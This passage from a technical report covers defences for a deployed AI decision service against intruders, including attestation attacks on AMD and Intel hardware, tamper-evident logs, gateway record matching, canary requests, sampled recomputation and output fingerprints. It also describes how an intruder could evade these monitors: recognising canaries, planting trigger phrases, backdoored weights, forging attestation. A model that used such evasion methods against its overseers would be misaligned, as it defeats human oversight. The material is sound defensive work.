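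Encryption also blocks the agency's own security tools. A kernel sensor on the host can't monitor activity inside a confidential virtual machine. The agency would have to move the sensor inside, where an intruder who controlled the virtual machine's kernel could tamper with it.

A hostile host can still drop or delay traffic. It cannot read the encrypted decisions, but it can see the length of each message. If approvals are consistently longer than refusals, the host could drop only the approvals. The agency can prevent this by padding every reply to the same length. The gateway would detect any missing reply, whatever its content.

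The host still shares physical hardware with the virtual machine (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, 2026), so it may learn more than message sizes. *SKYFALL* (2026) presents an attack that exploits this sharing on AMD processors to read protected data left in a cache. In a test, the researchers recovered a disk-encryption key. An intruder who stole the key to the agency's weights this way could copy the model, but the theft alone would not change any answers.

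### Software attacks on AMD's reports

A forged report defeats attestation more completely, because the Verifier approves software it has not checked. Researchers demonstrated three such attacks on AMD's SEV-SNP in 2026 without opening the server. All three require extensive control of the host, but confidential computing is supposed to withstand a hostile host.

The Fabricked attack changes how the processor routes memory traffic during start-up. Tom's Hardware reports that it worked every time, gave the host full access to protected memory and could forge attestation reports. AMD released fixes in late 2025, before the researchers published their findings. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) lists the minimum firmware versions that a Verifier can require, so the agency can reject unpatched machines.

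Mior, an attack from another ETH Zurich project, also targets the start-up process. AMD's security processor fills in the table of memory permissions and reads it back to check it. The attackers redirected this traffic to a graphics card they controlled, which returned the right values while part of the real table stayed empty. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that the attackers could then read and write a protected machine's memory in all 1,000 attempts. They also gave a malicious virtual machine the measurement of a harmless one.

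The attacker needs control of the hypervisor (the host software that runs virtual machines), the BIOS and a device such as a graphics card. AMD lists a firmware fix for Mior dated 12 August, and planned to send server makers a further update in December. A fix protects the agency only after the server maker has released it, the agency has installed it and the Verifier requires the new version.

BadFuse is harder to defend against because requiring a recent firmware version gives no protection. Shen and Qin extracted the secret from which AMD's third-generation server processors, called Milan, derive all their signing keys. They exploited a flaw that AMD had disclosed in 2021 to run their own code on the security processor, then used missing write protection on the chip's permanent settings to obtain the secret. An attacker who has it can forge a report for any firmware version.

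AMD replied that no action was necessary because the attack depends on a flaw it had already disclosed. That does not help anyone who has to judge an attestation report from a Milan processor. The agency should refuse such reports if its threat model includes a hostile host.

### Attacks on the memory bus

Other attacks require someone to open the server and fit an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot. SGX, which appears in the table, is an older Intel technology that protects individual programs.

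| Attack | Memory type | Cost of equipment | What the researchers achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM, 2025 | DDR4 | Under €50 | Extracted data from protected memory |
| WireTap, 2025 | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Obtained an SGX signing key in under 45 minutes and forged reports |
| TEE.fail, 2025 | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Obtained Intel signing keys and forged TDX reports |
| DDRop, 2026 | DDR5 | $159 | Gave a malicious TDX machine a trusted measurement |

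KU Leuven, whose researchers worked on Battering RAM, says the attack requires limited physical access to the motherboard. The details of WireTap come from *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*.

The TEE.fail attack works because the processor's memory encryption always turns the same data at the same address into the same encrypted value. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built a dictionary of these values, watched the memory while Intel's software signed a report, and worked out the signing key. With this key they could sign reports for machines that had no protection. They also presented another computer's NVIDIA report as their own, and ran AI workloads unprotected while passing both the Intel and NVIDIA checks. In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, Schneier (2025) notes that the attack takes about three minutes and also requires a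 compromised operating-system kernel.

For *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) built an interposer that makes the memory module discard a write and hides the error from the processor. The old data stay in place and still decrypt correctly, because the encryption does not check whether data are current. An attacker who drops the writes that should clear a new page table gains access to memory that TDX normally protects. The attacker needs physical access to the server once and control of its host software, but can do the rest remotely.

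Intel and AMD treat physical attacks as out of scope for these products. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's earlier position on WireTap and Battering RAM, and SC Media reported that neither company planned a fix for the TEE.fail attack. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel indicated that an update cannot change the memory encryption in existing processors. AMD did list fixes for another physical attack in August 2026, although its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) described the attack as out of scope.

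Schneier objects that physical access is the threat these products are meant to stop, and De Meulemeester and colleagues make a similar point. Customers buy confidential computing so that they do not have to trust the cloud provider, whose staff can reach the servers. The vendors' position is reasonable for an agency that trusts its provider's buildings and staff and worries mainly about remote intruders, but it offers little to an agency that lacks that trust.

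Even an agency with secure premises has to consider keys stolen elsewhere, because an attacker could buy a server, extract its signing key and use it to forge reports. Chuang and colleagues suggest accepting reports only from specific processors in secure locations. The agency could record the identity of each processor at installation and reject reports from any others, including those forged with the key from the attacker's server.

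### An order of adoption

A small team should start with signatures because they cost little and don't require special hardware:

1. Sign each image and each complete model folder, including the prompt template, with an identity that the replicas cannot use.
2. Configure the orchestrator to reject unsigned images, and have each replica check the model's signature before loading it.
3. Replace every replica from the signed image at regular intervals, such as once a day, to remove changes made only in memory.
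4. If the host or its administrators are a serious concern, rent confidential machines from a provider that also offers a verification service.

A small team that built its own Verifier would have to maintain expected values, certificates and firmware rules, and a mistake could stop every new replica from starting. The team would probably gain more by spending that time reviewing what goes into the image.

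A large team should take the same first three steps, then add attestation gradually:

1. Run the Verifier without enforcement for several releases, and correct the expected values until healthy replicas stop failing.
2. Release decryption keys only to replicas that pass, and have the gateway refuse the rest.
3. Move to confidential processors and GPUs where the host is a realistic threat, after measuring the overhead on the service's own requests.
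4. Accept only listed processors, and practise raising the minimum firmware version a few replicas at a time.

The large team should run at least two Verifiers on separate machines. If both fail, replicas that already hold a key can keep working, but the agency can't start new ones, even to replace a replica it suspects has been tampered with.

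## Keeping records that a compromised service cannot rewrite

An intruder can take over a replica hours after it has passed attestation. If the replica's log is on the same machine, the intruder can edit the entries that show the break-in and control every entry that follows. Cryptography can protect the earlier entries but not the later ones because, as Schneier and Kelsey point out in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, a machine under an attacker's control will write whatever the attacker wants. The agency can therefore aim to detect any change to records written before the compromise, and to catch false records written afterwards by comparing sources that one intruder is unlikely to control together.

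Sending each record to a safe machine as soon as it is created would achieve the first aim without special cryptography if the connection were always fast and reliable. But real connections have delays and outages, and someone may later question whether the safe copy is genuine.

### Linking records in a hash chain

A tamper-evident log is a record built so that later changes or deletions can be detected. Most start with a hash chain, in which each record gets a hash that depends on its own contents and on the previous hash:

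h(i) = H(h(i−1), record i)

Suppose a replica refuses an application and logs the decision as record 20,000. If someone later changes "refused" to "approved", the record no longer matches its stored hash. Replacing that hash breaks the link to record 20,001, so hiding the change would mean replacing every later hash too. Deleting a record or swapping two records also breaks the chain.

But the hash formula contains no secret, so an intruder who controls the host can change record 20,000 and recompute every hash after it to produce a different but valid chain. A program that checked only the log file would accept the rewritten version. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a prototype that chains its records with this kind of formula, starting from a fixed value.

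*AuditWeave* (2026), which presents a similar log for AI workflows, measured about 22 microseconds to record and hash one event. At that speed, an intruder could rebuild a replica's whole daily log of 50,000 records in about 1.1 seconds. To prevent this, the log needs either a secret that the intruder cannot obtain or a copy of a recent hash stored where the intruder cannot reach it.

### Keys that change after every record

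A message authentication code, or tag, works like a hash that requires a secret key. An ordinary key would not help, because the intruder would find it in the replica's memory and use it to forge tags for old records. Bellare and Yee (2001), in *Forward-Security in Private-Key Cryptography*, studied keys that evolve, so that stealing the current key does not reveal earlier ones. Schneier and Kelsey combined such keys with a hash chain:

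1. Before the first record, the replica shares a secret key, A(1), with a verifier on a separate machine.
2. For record i, the replica computes the chain hash h(i) and then a tag from A(i) and h(i).
3. The replica computes the next key, A(i+1) = H(A(i)), and erases A(i).

An intruder who breaks in after record 20,000 finds only A(20,001). The intruder cannot reverse the hash function to recover A(20,000), and so cannot produce valid tags for altered versions of the earlier records. The verifier still has A(1) and can use it to compute every key and check every tag.

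This protection depends on the replica erasing its old keys. If the host saves snapshots of a virtual machine's memory, an old snapshot may still contain a key. The verifier also needs strong protection, because anyone who steals A(1) can forge the entire log.

A verifier that checks only the newest tag can miss altered records. Ma and Tsudik's *A New Approach to Secure Logging* describes an intruder who alters records from before the break-in, recomputes the chain and leaves the old tags unchanged. The intruder has the current key, so the newest tag is valid for the altered chain. The old tags no longer match, so checking them would expose the change.

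Some systems seal records in groups instead of one at a time. *Forward Secure Sealing* describes how Ghaf, an operating-system project, seals its audit journal at regular intervals and then changes the key. Sealing less often saves work but leaves the records written since the last seal open to change.

### Short proofs with Merkle trees

A hash chain is an awkward way to prove one fact. If an applicant appealed against a refusal, the agency would have to produce a long stretch of the chain to show that the record was genuine. A Merkle tree makes the proof much shorter by hashing records in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until one hash remains. With four records:

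left = H(H(record 1), H(record 2))

right = H(H(record 3), H(record 4))

root = H(left, right)

To prove that record 3 belongs to the log, the agency supplies the record, the hash of record 4 and the value "left". The applicant's expert can compute "right" and then the root, and compare that root with the one the agency stored at the time. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. In a log of 50,000 records, the proof contains 16 hashes, or 512 bytes if each hash is 32 bytes long, and it does not reveal the contents of any other application.

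Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, adapted Merkle trees for logs that keep growing. In a log of 80 million events, a proof that one event was present took 3 KB, compared with about 800 MB for a hash chain. Their design can also prove that today's log contains yesterday's log unchanged, without sending either one in full.

An intruder might keep two versions of a log and show each to a different auditor. Each version can be valid by itself, so Crosby and Wallach have auditors exchange the root hashes they receive and demand proof that later ones extend earlier ones. This works only if at least one auditor is honest and someone runs the checks.

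### Anchors and the last 35 requests

An anchor is a fingerprint of the log so far, stored where the logging machine cannot change it. The fingerprint can be the latest hash in a chain or the root of a Merkle tree. If an intruder later rewrites a record that the anchor covers, the fingerprint recomputed from the log will not match the anchor.

In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tested what each layer adds by tampering with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions, including the last. A hash chain exposed nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions, but missed changes to the last event because nothing followed it. Adding Merkle roots for batches of 100 events exposed every edit and deletion. Neither method could detect that the whole log had been replaced with another version, but comparing the replacement with the anchors exposed it every time.

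An anchor protects only the records that already exist when it is stored. One of the agency's replicas handles 50,000 requests a day, so the number that arrive between anchors 60 seconds apart is:

50,000 × 60 / 86,400 ≈ 35

If the log has only a hash chain, an intruder who takes over just before the next anchor can rewrite the records of about 35 requests without detection. The average is about half that, because the break-in can happen at any point in the minute between anchors. A poisoned image in all 20 replicas would expose up to about 694 requests.

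| Time between anchors | Requests exposed on one replica | Anchors a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | Fewer than 1 | 86,400 |
| 10 seconds | 6 | 8,640 |
| 60 seconds | 35 | 1,440 |
| 15 minutes | 521 | 96 |
| 1 hour | 2,083 | 24 |

The agency can combine the latest hashes from all 20 replicas into one Merkle tree each minute and store its root as an anchor. At 32 bytes per root, a day's anchors take up about 46 KB. The machine that stores them should collect the hashes itself and raise an alarm if one is late, since a compromised replica could otherwise delay its hash to gain more time to rewrite its records. The replicas should not have permission to replace or delete anchors.

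A public blockchain can hold anchors, but it is rarely necessary. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimated the cost of 1,000 anchors at $6,885 on Ethereum's main network and $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. At those rates, one anchor a minute would cost the agency about $9,900 a day on the main network or $3.30 a day on the cheaper one. The researchers recommend public chains for disputes between parties that have not agreed on who should keep the evidence. For internal audits, they consider a hash chain in write-once storage sufficient.

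The agency could also lock a replica's record of each request as soon as the replica sends its answer. *IMMACULATE* (2026) proposes a service that returns a cryptographic commitment, similar to a fingerprint, with every response. The commitment covers the scores behind the answer, but a replica could commit to its log record in the same way. If the gateway kept these commitments, an intruder could no longer rewrite the record of any answered request without creating a mismatch.

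Anchors preserve false entries as well as true ones, so they mainly protect evidence of how the intruder got in and what the replica did before the intrusion.

### Detecting missing endings

Evolving keys prevent an intruder from altering the 35 exposed records, but not from deleting them. Ma and Tsudik call the removal of the newest records a truncation attack. The remaining records still have correct hashes and tags, so the log appears to end a little earlier.

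Sequence numbers reveal records deleted from the middle of a log, but not records deleted from the end. *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (Yağız, Horasan and Yurttakal, 2026) suggests storing the number of records with each anchor. If the last anchor covers 20,000 records and the log now has 19,980, someone has removed at least 20.

Heartbeats can expose deletions from the end of the log since the last anchor. The replica writes a numbered record at a fixed interval, say every 10 seconds, even when it has no requests. A verifier that knows the interval can calculate how many heartbeats the log should contain. An intruder who deletes the last few cannot create replacements with valid tags, because the keys for those positions no longer exist.

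The intruder could instead crash the replica so that the missing records look like a result of the crash. Schneier and Kelsey's design helps because a log that closes normally ends with a special final record. The agency should investigate any log that lacks one and compare it with the gateway's records for the same minutes. Most cases will be ordinary crashes, but the comparison can show which requests are missing from the log.

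The way a system stores tags can also make truncation possible. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) reports that one earlier system kept every tag in readable form beside the log, so an intruder could delete the newest records and restore the tag that was current before they were written. The paper's own system, Nitro, keeps one running tag in memory and encrypts any copy it saves.

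### Recording a break-in before the intruder can erase it

The inference server's log may contain nothing about a break-in. The operating system's audit log, which covers the same kinds of events as a kernel sensor, often contains better evidence. But its records pass through buffers before they reach storage, and an intruder who gains control quickly enough can erase them while they are still in the buffers.

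In *Sealing the Window*, Mishra and Sekar tested published attacks on three recent Linux flaws, and every attack gained full control in under 15 milliseconds. Anchoring records every 60 seconds is far too slow to save the last traces of such an attack, so the system must tag each record on creation or move it out of the attacker's reach within milliseconds.

Mishra and Sekar's system, WinSeal, streams records to a remote server that accepts new entries but never changes old ones, and most records are exposed to tampering for only 0.7 to 5 milliseconds. It can also tag each record inside the kernel. The key for each tag depends on the record's sequence number, so the verifier can still check later records if the system drops a few under heavy load.

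Some older designs drop records under heavy load, which is a serious weakness. In seven stress tests by Zhao and colleagues, the tamper-evident system QuickLog2 lost between 31% and 98% of its log data, while Nitro lost at most 2.2%. An intruder could deliberately create such a load to keep important records out of the log.

Protecting request records adds little overhead to a language-model service. *CascadeLedger* (2026) measured the overhead of a recorder in the path of language-model requests. The table compares it with the overhead of other systems, including HitchHiker, which Zhang, Zeng and colleagues built to protect logs from a compromised operating system (*The HitchHiker's Guide to High-Assurance System Observability Protection with Efficient Permission Switches*, 2024).

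| Source | What the system records | Measured cost or speed |
|---|---|---|
| *AuditWeave* | Steps in an AI workflow | 22 microseconds per event |
| Bindschaedler and colleagues | Actions of an AI agent | 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event |
| *CascadeLedger* | Language-model requests | 0.24 milliseconds and 1,168 bytes per request |
| Yağız and colleagues | Batches of device logs | More than 130,000 records a second |
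| Mishra and Sekar | Operating-system events | 9.5% overhead with fast streaming, 15% with tags as well |
| Zhang and colleagues | System, application and network events | About 6% overhead on average |

These figures come from different machines and workloads, so they can't be used to rank the systems by speed. They are enough to show that each of the agency's replicas, which receives a request every 1.7 seconds, could easily protect its request log. Operating-system logs are harder to protect because they can contain far more records. A busy web server in Zhang and colleagues' tests produced almost 79,000 records a second, or about 1.7 terabytes a day at the average record size. The agency should therefore record only the operating-system events it would use in an investigation, such as new programs, changed libraries and unexpected connections.

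### Recording each exchange at the gateway

The agency needs the gateway's own records to detect false reports made after the compromise. The gateway should give each delivery to a replica a unique number and record that number, the replica's identity, the time, the request and the response. It should then send the record to a store that neither the replicas nor their hosts can change.

The replica logs the same number with its own record of the request and decision. A separate program matches the two sets of records every few minutes. Each retry needs its own number, because the gateway may send an application to a second replica after the first times out. Both replicas can then have genuine records of the application, although the applicant received only one answer.

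The program should treat missing records and contradictory ones differently. If timeouts affect 0.1% of requests, a healthy replica will have about 50 incomplete matches a day. An alarm for each would be useless, so the agency should look for an unusual increase. But a single contradiction, such as a log that shows a refusal when the gateway received an approval, justifies an investigation, even if the intruder has spread the 500 false approvals so thinly that no replica's total stands out.

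If the program compares hashes instead of full text, both sides must write the data in exactly the same form. An extra space or a different way of writing a number would change the hash and cause a false alarm. Bindschaedler and colleagues avoid this by using a standard binary format with fixed rules for numbers and field order.

Each comparison exposes some lies and misses others.

| Comparison | What it exposes | What it misses |
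|---|---|---|
| Gateway's and replica's request counts | Missing or invented requests | False details in a record; one deletion balanced by one invention |
| Gateway's and replica's decisions for each request | Approvals logged as refusals | Wrong decisions that the replica logs accurately |
| Gateway's request and the replica's logged input | Applications altered before the replica logs them | Applications altered after logging |
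| Gateway's approvals and actual payments | Payments without an approval; approvals missing from the gateway's records | False approvals that the gateway recorded |
| Gateway's and network sensor's traffic counts | Traffic that bypasses the gateway; messages missing from its records | False content in an ordinary message |
| Replica's and hypervisor's lists of running programs | Programs that the replica's operating system hides | Malicious code inside an approved program |

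An intruder can avoid every mismatch in the table by changing decisions inside the inference server and logging the changed decisions accurately. Only recomputing the decisions would then expose the tampering.

A compromised gateway can also falsify records, and attackers have broken into real gateways, as the LiteLLM cases show. The gateway could send the applicant an approval but record the replica's original refusal, so its records would still match the replica's. Payment records would expose the difference if the payment system keeps its own record of the decisions it receives. The agency should give different people control of the gateway, the replicas and the payment system, so that one stolen account cannot change all three.

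Schneier and Kelsey suggest another way to make old records harder to rewrite, in which machines periodically exchange their latest hashes and enter them in each other's logs. If the gateway's log contains a hash from each replica, and each replica's log contains one from the gateway, an intruder who rewrites one log will leave it inconsistent with the hashes stored elsewhere. This also gives the agency some protection if the anchor store fails, although it adds little if the same intruder controls every machine.

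### Sensors outside the host

A sensor on the host is useful until an intruder takes over the host's kernel. Some network cards have their own processor, memory and operating system, so they can record traffic without relying on the host, including which addresses a replica contacted, when, and how much data it sent. The agency's replicas should communicate only with the gateway and a few internal services, so any other destination would deserve attention.

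Unless the sensor has the keys, it cannot read encrypted messages and so cannot distinguish a false approval from a genuine one, particularly if the agency pads every reply to the same length. The host must also be unable to reprogram the card, so the agency should manage the card through a separate network.

A hypervisor running beneath a virtual machine can inspect the machine's memory to find running programs and record some of the requests they make, even if an intruder controls the machine's kernel. This protection fails if the intruder escapes from the virtual machine and takes over the hypervisor. Zhang and colleagues cite research finding that about 72% of known flaws in KVM and 81% of those in Xen, two widely used hypervisors, could lead to an attack on the host.

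HitchHiker protects records with a small program that runs below the hypervisor on ARM processors. The operating system collects records in a batch. A hardware timer, which the operating system cannot delay, then triggers a change in memory permissions that makes the batch read-only to the operating system. Records can be altered for between 0.1 and about 1 millisecond before this happens. Even with the longest delay, at least 97% of records survived the strongest attack that Zhang and colleagues tested. The lost records all concerned the attack's final step, which loaded malicious code into the kernel.

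*HARDLOG* (Ahmad, Lee and Peinado, 2022) stores the log on a separate audit device. According to Mishra and Sekar, the device accepts new entries but does not let the host change old ones. The system saves the most critical events immediately and the rest within 15 milliseconds. It needs special hardware and a modified Linux, which would make it harder to use in a rented cloud service.

Confidential computing protects a replica from the hypervisor, so the agency cannot also use the hypervisor to inspect that replica. An agency that distrusts its cloud provider should choose confidential computing and rely on the gateway and network sensors. An agency that runs its own machines may gain more from inspection, because its main concern is probably an intruder inside the replica.

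### Storage, retention and private applications

Storage depends mainly on whether the agency keeps the full text. If each application and its answer take up 8 KB, then at 1,000,000 requests a day the gateway's records would grow by 8 GB a day, or about 2.9 TB a year. At CascadeLedger's 1,168 bytes per request, a log without the text would grow by about 430 GB a year. Storing one 32-byte hash of each request and one of each answer would take about 23 GB a year, plus space for identifiers and times.

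Recording the model's internal scores as well can take more storage. *IMMACULATE* estimates about 1 KB per token for the largest open models. If each decision had 20 tokens, that would add 20 GB a day, so the agency might keep those scores only for a short time.

Cryptography can reveal a deletion but cannot prevent one. Schneier and Kelsey note that preventing deletion requires storage that nobody can erase, such as a write-once disk or a paper printout. Cloud storage can offer similar protection by locking a file against changes and deletion until a chosen date. The agency should use a setting that its administrators cannot override, because an intruder may steal an administrator's account.

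Write-once storage also preserves mistakes. If a replica accidentally logs a password, nobody can remove it until the retention period ends. An intruder could also run up costs by filling the store with junk. The agency should limit how much each replica can write and check each record's format before accepting it. When a replica exceeds its limit, the store should raise an alarm and keep accepting the gateway's records, so that an intruder cannot use the limit to stop all logging.

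Applications may contain details of people's income, health and families, so a complete log would be valuable to a thief. Storing only hashes reduces that risk. If someone later produces the original application, the agency can check that it matches the hash. But the agency cannot use hashes to recover a lost application, search for a trigger phrase or run an old request through a trusted reference copy.

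An ordinary hash may not keep a short or predictable text private either. A thief who has the hash of a decision can hash "approved" and "refused" and see which one matches. Someone who knows everything in an application except a monthly income between 0 and 9,999 needs at most 10,000 guesses to find it. Adding a long random value to each text before hashing prevents this, as long as the agency stores that value separately and keeps it secret.

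Encryption lets the agency keep the full text with less risk. Bindschaedler and colleagues put only hashes and basic details in the tamper-evident log and store the encrypted contents elsewhere. They derive a different key for each event, so an operator can let an auditor read three events out of a thousand without revealing the rest. Destroying a key can make a record unreadable without breaking the log, because the log contains only the record's hash and basic details. But in their design, the operator must also destroy or replace the batch key, since anyone who has it can derive the individual keys again. A separate random key for each application would make individual deletion simpler, but the agency would have to store a million new keys a day.

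The keys must not stay on the machine that writes the log. *Proteus* (2026) describes a logging system for personal devices that changes its encryption key every day, so an intruder who steals today's key cannot read earlier logs. The intruder can still read everything from the current day and see the times, categories and sizes of older records. The agency should therefore pad its stored records, as well as its replies, to hide their sizes.

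Crosby and Wallach's tree also lets a log delete expired records under agreed rules and still prove that it has kept every record that should remain. An agency could keep the encrypted text for as long as it might need to investigate or hear an appeal, then delete the text and retain the hashes and anchors. It should keep the text for a generous period, because intruders may remain unnoticed for months and the agency can't recompute the decisions once the text is gone.

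## Checking outputs from outside the service

If the gateway's and replica's records match, the agency knows what the replica returned, but not whether the approved model would have made the same decision. To find out, it needs a source of correct answers that the intruder does not control. The table compares four checks an operator can run from outside the serving process.

| Check | What it catches | Cost | What it misses |
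|---|---|---|---|
| Canary requests | Faults that affect many kinds of request | A few thousand extra requests a day | Triggers that the canaries lack; intruders who recognise canaries |
| Recomputation on a trusted reference copy | Wrong answers in the sample, whatever the trigger | A fifth of one replica's capacity for a 1% sample | Answers outside the sample; faults that the reference copy shares |
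| Statistical comparison of outputs | A different model; changes to a large share of answers | A few hundred requests per test | Rare changes |
| Checksums of weights in memory | Altered weights, even if their trigger never appears | Reading all the weights at each check | Altered code, prompts, caches and responses |

### Canary requests

A canary request is a test request with a known correct answer, sent through the live service. The agency could write applications that the approved model clearly refuses, submit them as an applicant would, and raise an alarm if one comes back approved. Canaries contain no real person's data. They also test the whole route to the applicant, so they can expose a gateway that changes an answer after recording it.

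The agency can detect random tampering by sending enough canaries. Suppose an intruder changes 500 of one replica's 35,000 daily refusals, chosen at random, into approvals. Each canary that reaches that replica and should be refused then has a 1 in 70 chance of being approved. For a 95% chance of at least one false approval, the replica must receive 209 such canaries. The gateway shares requests among 20 replicas, so the agency would have to send about 4,200, or 0.4% of a day's traffic.

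This calculation doesn't work when the tampering depends on a hidden trigger. If a share q of the canaries meets the intruder's condition, the chance that at least one of m canaries exposes the tampering is 1 − (1 − q)^m. If the trigger is a phrase the intruder invented, no canary will contain it, so q is zero and, as with an accuracy test, the chance of detection is zero for any number of canaries.

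An intruder may also recognise the canaries. Code in the serving process could detect an application that arrives every morning with the same text and leave its result unchanged. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem for customers who test a model provider only with the randomness setting at zero. A dishonest provider could serve those requests properly and use a worse model for the rest. *IMMACULATE* proposes that auditors send requests that look like any other user's and demand evidence only after the answers have arrived.

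The agency could make new canaries by changing the names and amounts in old applications, then send them at random times. It would first need to run each one through a trusted copy of the model to learn the correct answer. The payment system would need a list of the canaries so that it never pays an invented applicant, but the replicas should not have access to that list.

### Recomputing a sample of real decisions

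After the gateway delivers a decision, a program selects that decision for checking with a fixed probability s, takes the application from the gateway's records and runs it through the trusted reference copy of the model. The intruder cannot behave well only for selected applications, because the selection happens after the decision is delivered. Tampering only with applications that contain a trigger phrase doesn't help either, since the sample is drawn from real traffic, which includes those applications.

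Each altered decision escapes selection with probability 1 − s. If the program makes every selection independently, n altered decisions all escape with probability (1 − s)^n. The chance of catching at least one is therefore:

P = 1 − (1 − s)^n

If the reference copy exposes every altered decision in the sample, an intruder alters 500 decisions a day, and the sampling rate is 0.1%, the probability P of catching at least one altered decision in a day is 1 − 0.999^500, or 39%. P reaches 95% after ln 0.05 / ln 0.999, or about 2,994, altered decisions, which takes about six days.

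| Sampling rate | Decisions recomputed a day | Chance of detection within a day | Time to reach 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 39% | 6 days |
| 1% | 10,000 | 99.3% | 14 hours |
| 5% | 50,000 | Over 99.99% | 2.8 hours |

One machine of the same kind as a replica could recompute 5% of the traffic.

If a fraction s of decisions is sampled, a 95% chance of detection requires about 3/s altered decisions. With a 1% sample, an intruder who changed five decisions a day would take about 60 days to reach that number, and a single decision altered to favour one applicant would go undetected 99 times out of 100. If the reference copy exposes only a fraction r of the altered decisions it recomputes, s should be replaced with rs in the formula.

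The agency can improve these odds without recomputing more decisions if it knows which outcome an intruder would want. All 500 altered decisions are approvals, and the service approves about 300,500 applications a day. If the agency used its 1,000 daily recomputations only on approvals, it would sample 0.33% of them, and the chance of detection within a day would rise from 39% to 81%. But it would miss an intruder who turned approvals into refusals, so it should keep part of the sample for refusals.

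The reference copy must not share the replicas' faults. If it starts from the same poisoned image, or loads the same weights with a backdoor from contaminated training data, it will make the same false approvals. The agency should build the reference machine's software separately and could even use a different inference server, but different software also produces more disagreements unrelated to tampering.

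### Why honest machines disagree

Computers round the result of each floating-point operation, so the order of additions can affect the total. Between 2,048 and 4,096, the half-precision format can represent only even numbers. Adding 1 to 2,048 gives 2,049, which rounds back to 2,048, and adding another 1 gives 2,048 again. Adding the two 1s first gives 2, which brings the total to 2,050.

A GPU adds many numbers in parallel, in an order that depends on how the software divides the work. This division often depends on the batch, the group of requests that the server processes together, which changes with traffic. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which 1,000 runs of one prompt on the same inference engine produced 80 different outputs, even though the engine always chose the highest-scoring token. In mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few specialised parts,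 other users' requests can also affect which parts process it. *Hawkeye* (2026) reports that the matrix units in different GPUs also round and accumulate numbers differently, often without public documentation.

Random sampling causes much larger differences. If a server draws tokens at random, it and the reference copy can give good but unrelated answers to the same prompt unless both use the same seed, the number that determines the random draws.

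For the agency's model, rounding can change a decision only when "approve" and "refuse" have nearly equal scores. Suppose it reverses one decision in 10,000. A 1% sample would then contain about one disagreement a day caused by rounding, along with about five false approvals from the compromised replica. The rounding disagreements should come from all 20 replicas, go in both directions and involve nearly equal scores. The false approvals all come from one replica, usually in cases where "refuse" should have scored clearly higher. An intruder who adds 0.5 to every "approve" score would be harder to detect, but after enough samples the one-sided disagreements would still reveal the tampering.

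Operators can also remove most of the rounding differences. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that vLLM and SGLang, another inference server, have adopted modes that make outputs repeatable. The system described in the paper generates tokens quickly, checks them with a repeatable calculation and rolls back any that differ. If the reference copy runs the same model and software in such a mode on the same type of GPU, the agency can require an exact match.

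Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that ordinary engines can also be repeatable to the last bit if the verifier knows the conditions of the original run and the software avoids certain parallel operations. Cankaya used a software emulator to reproduce results from several NVIDIA GPUs without the same hardware. The replica would have to report the run conditions and could report them falsely, but false conditions could make a false decision pass the check only where rounding could have reversed the decision.

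### Token-DiFR and TOPLOC

Where exact matches are impractical, a verifier can measure how far an answer is from the expected one. Karvonen and colleagues built Token-DiFR to do this for text that a server has sampled at random. Many servers, including vLLM, choose a token by adding random noise to every token's score and taking the highest total:

total = score + temperature × noise

The temperature controls how random the choice of token is, and the seed determines the noise added to each token's score. A verifier with the same seed can therefore calculate which token should have had the highest total. Token-DiFR records the gap between that total and the total of the token the server returned. If the two tokens are the same, the gap is zero. If the temperature is zero and "refuse" scores 4 points higher than "approve", a server that falsely returns "approve" produces a gap of 4.

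The verifier can feed the prompt and the finished answer through the model together instead of generating the answer again. This is typically three to five times as fast as generation, and it prevents one early difference from changing every later token in the comparison.

The tests covered three models in nine configurations each, with about a million output tokens per configuration. More than 98% of tokens matched exactly between honest machines. After 300 tokens, Token-DiFR almost perfectly separated honest outputs from those of a model with weights compressed to 4 bits (an AUC above 0.999, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). Compression of only the cached context to 8 bits was harder to detect, typically requiring 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. For one mixture-of-experts model, when the honest outputs came from several kinds of GPU, the standard score could not reliably detect a temperature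 of 1.1 instead of 1.0.

These tests averaged the gaps over many tokens because they were designed to find faults that affect everything a provider serves. Averaging is a poor way to find a few changed decisions. If 1% of a replica's one-token decisions have a gap of 4, the average gap rises by only 0.04. The agency should therefore examine the largest gaps individually. When the researchers simulated a bug that affected 1% of tokens, they also got better results on the difficult model by giving more weight to rare, large gaps.

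TOPLOC, an earlier method, compares values inside the model. While generating an answer, the server records the 128 largest values in the model's last hidden layer and their positions, then compresses them into a fingerprint. The verifier runs the same text through its own copy of the model and checks that the values are close. Activation-DiFR, also from Karvonen and colleagues, instead multiplies all the values by a random matrix to produce a few numbers. It detected the use of 4-bit weights almost perfectly from two tokens.

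| Detecting an 8-bit cache at an AUC of 0.999 | TOPLOC | Activation-DiFR |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, same type of GPU | 0.63 bytes per token | 0.31 bytes per token |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, same type of GPU | 0.56 bytes per token | 0.28 bytes per token |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, different types of GPU | 32 bytes per token | 7.25 bytes per token |

Neither fingerprint would protect the agency against false approvals. Both confirm that the right model processed the text, but the model may not have generated that text. An intruder could replace "refused" with "approved", run the changed text through the genuine model and send a valid fingerprint. The methods are more useful against a provider that substitutes a cheaper model to save money, because producing a valid fingerprint requires running the expensive one.

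### Comparing the distribution of outputs

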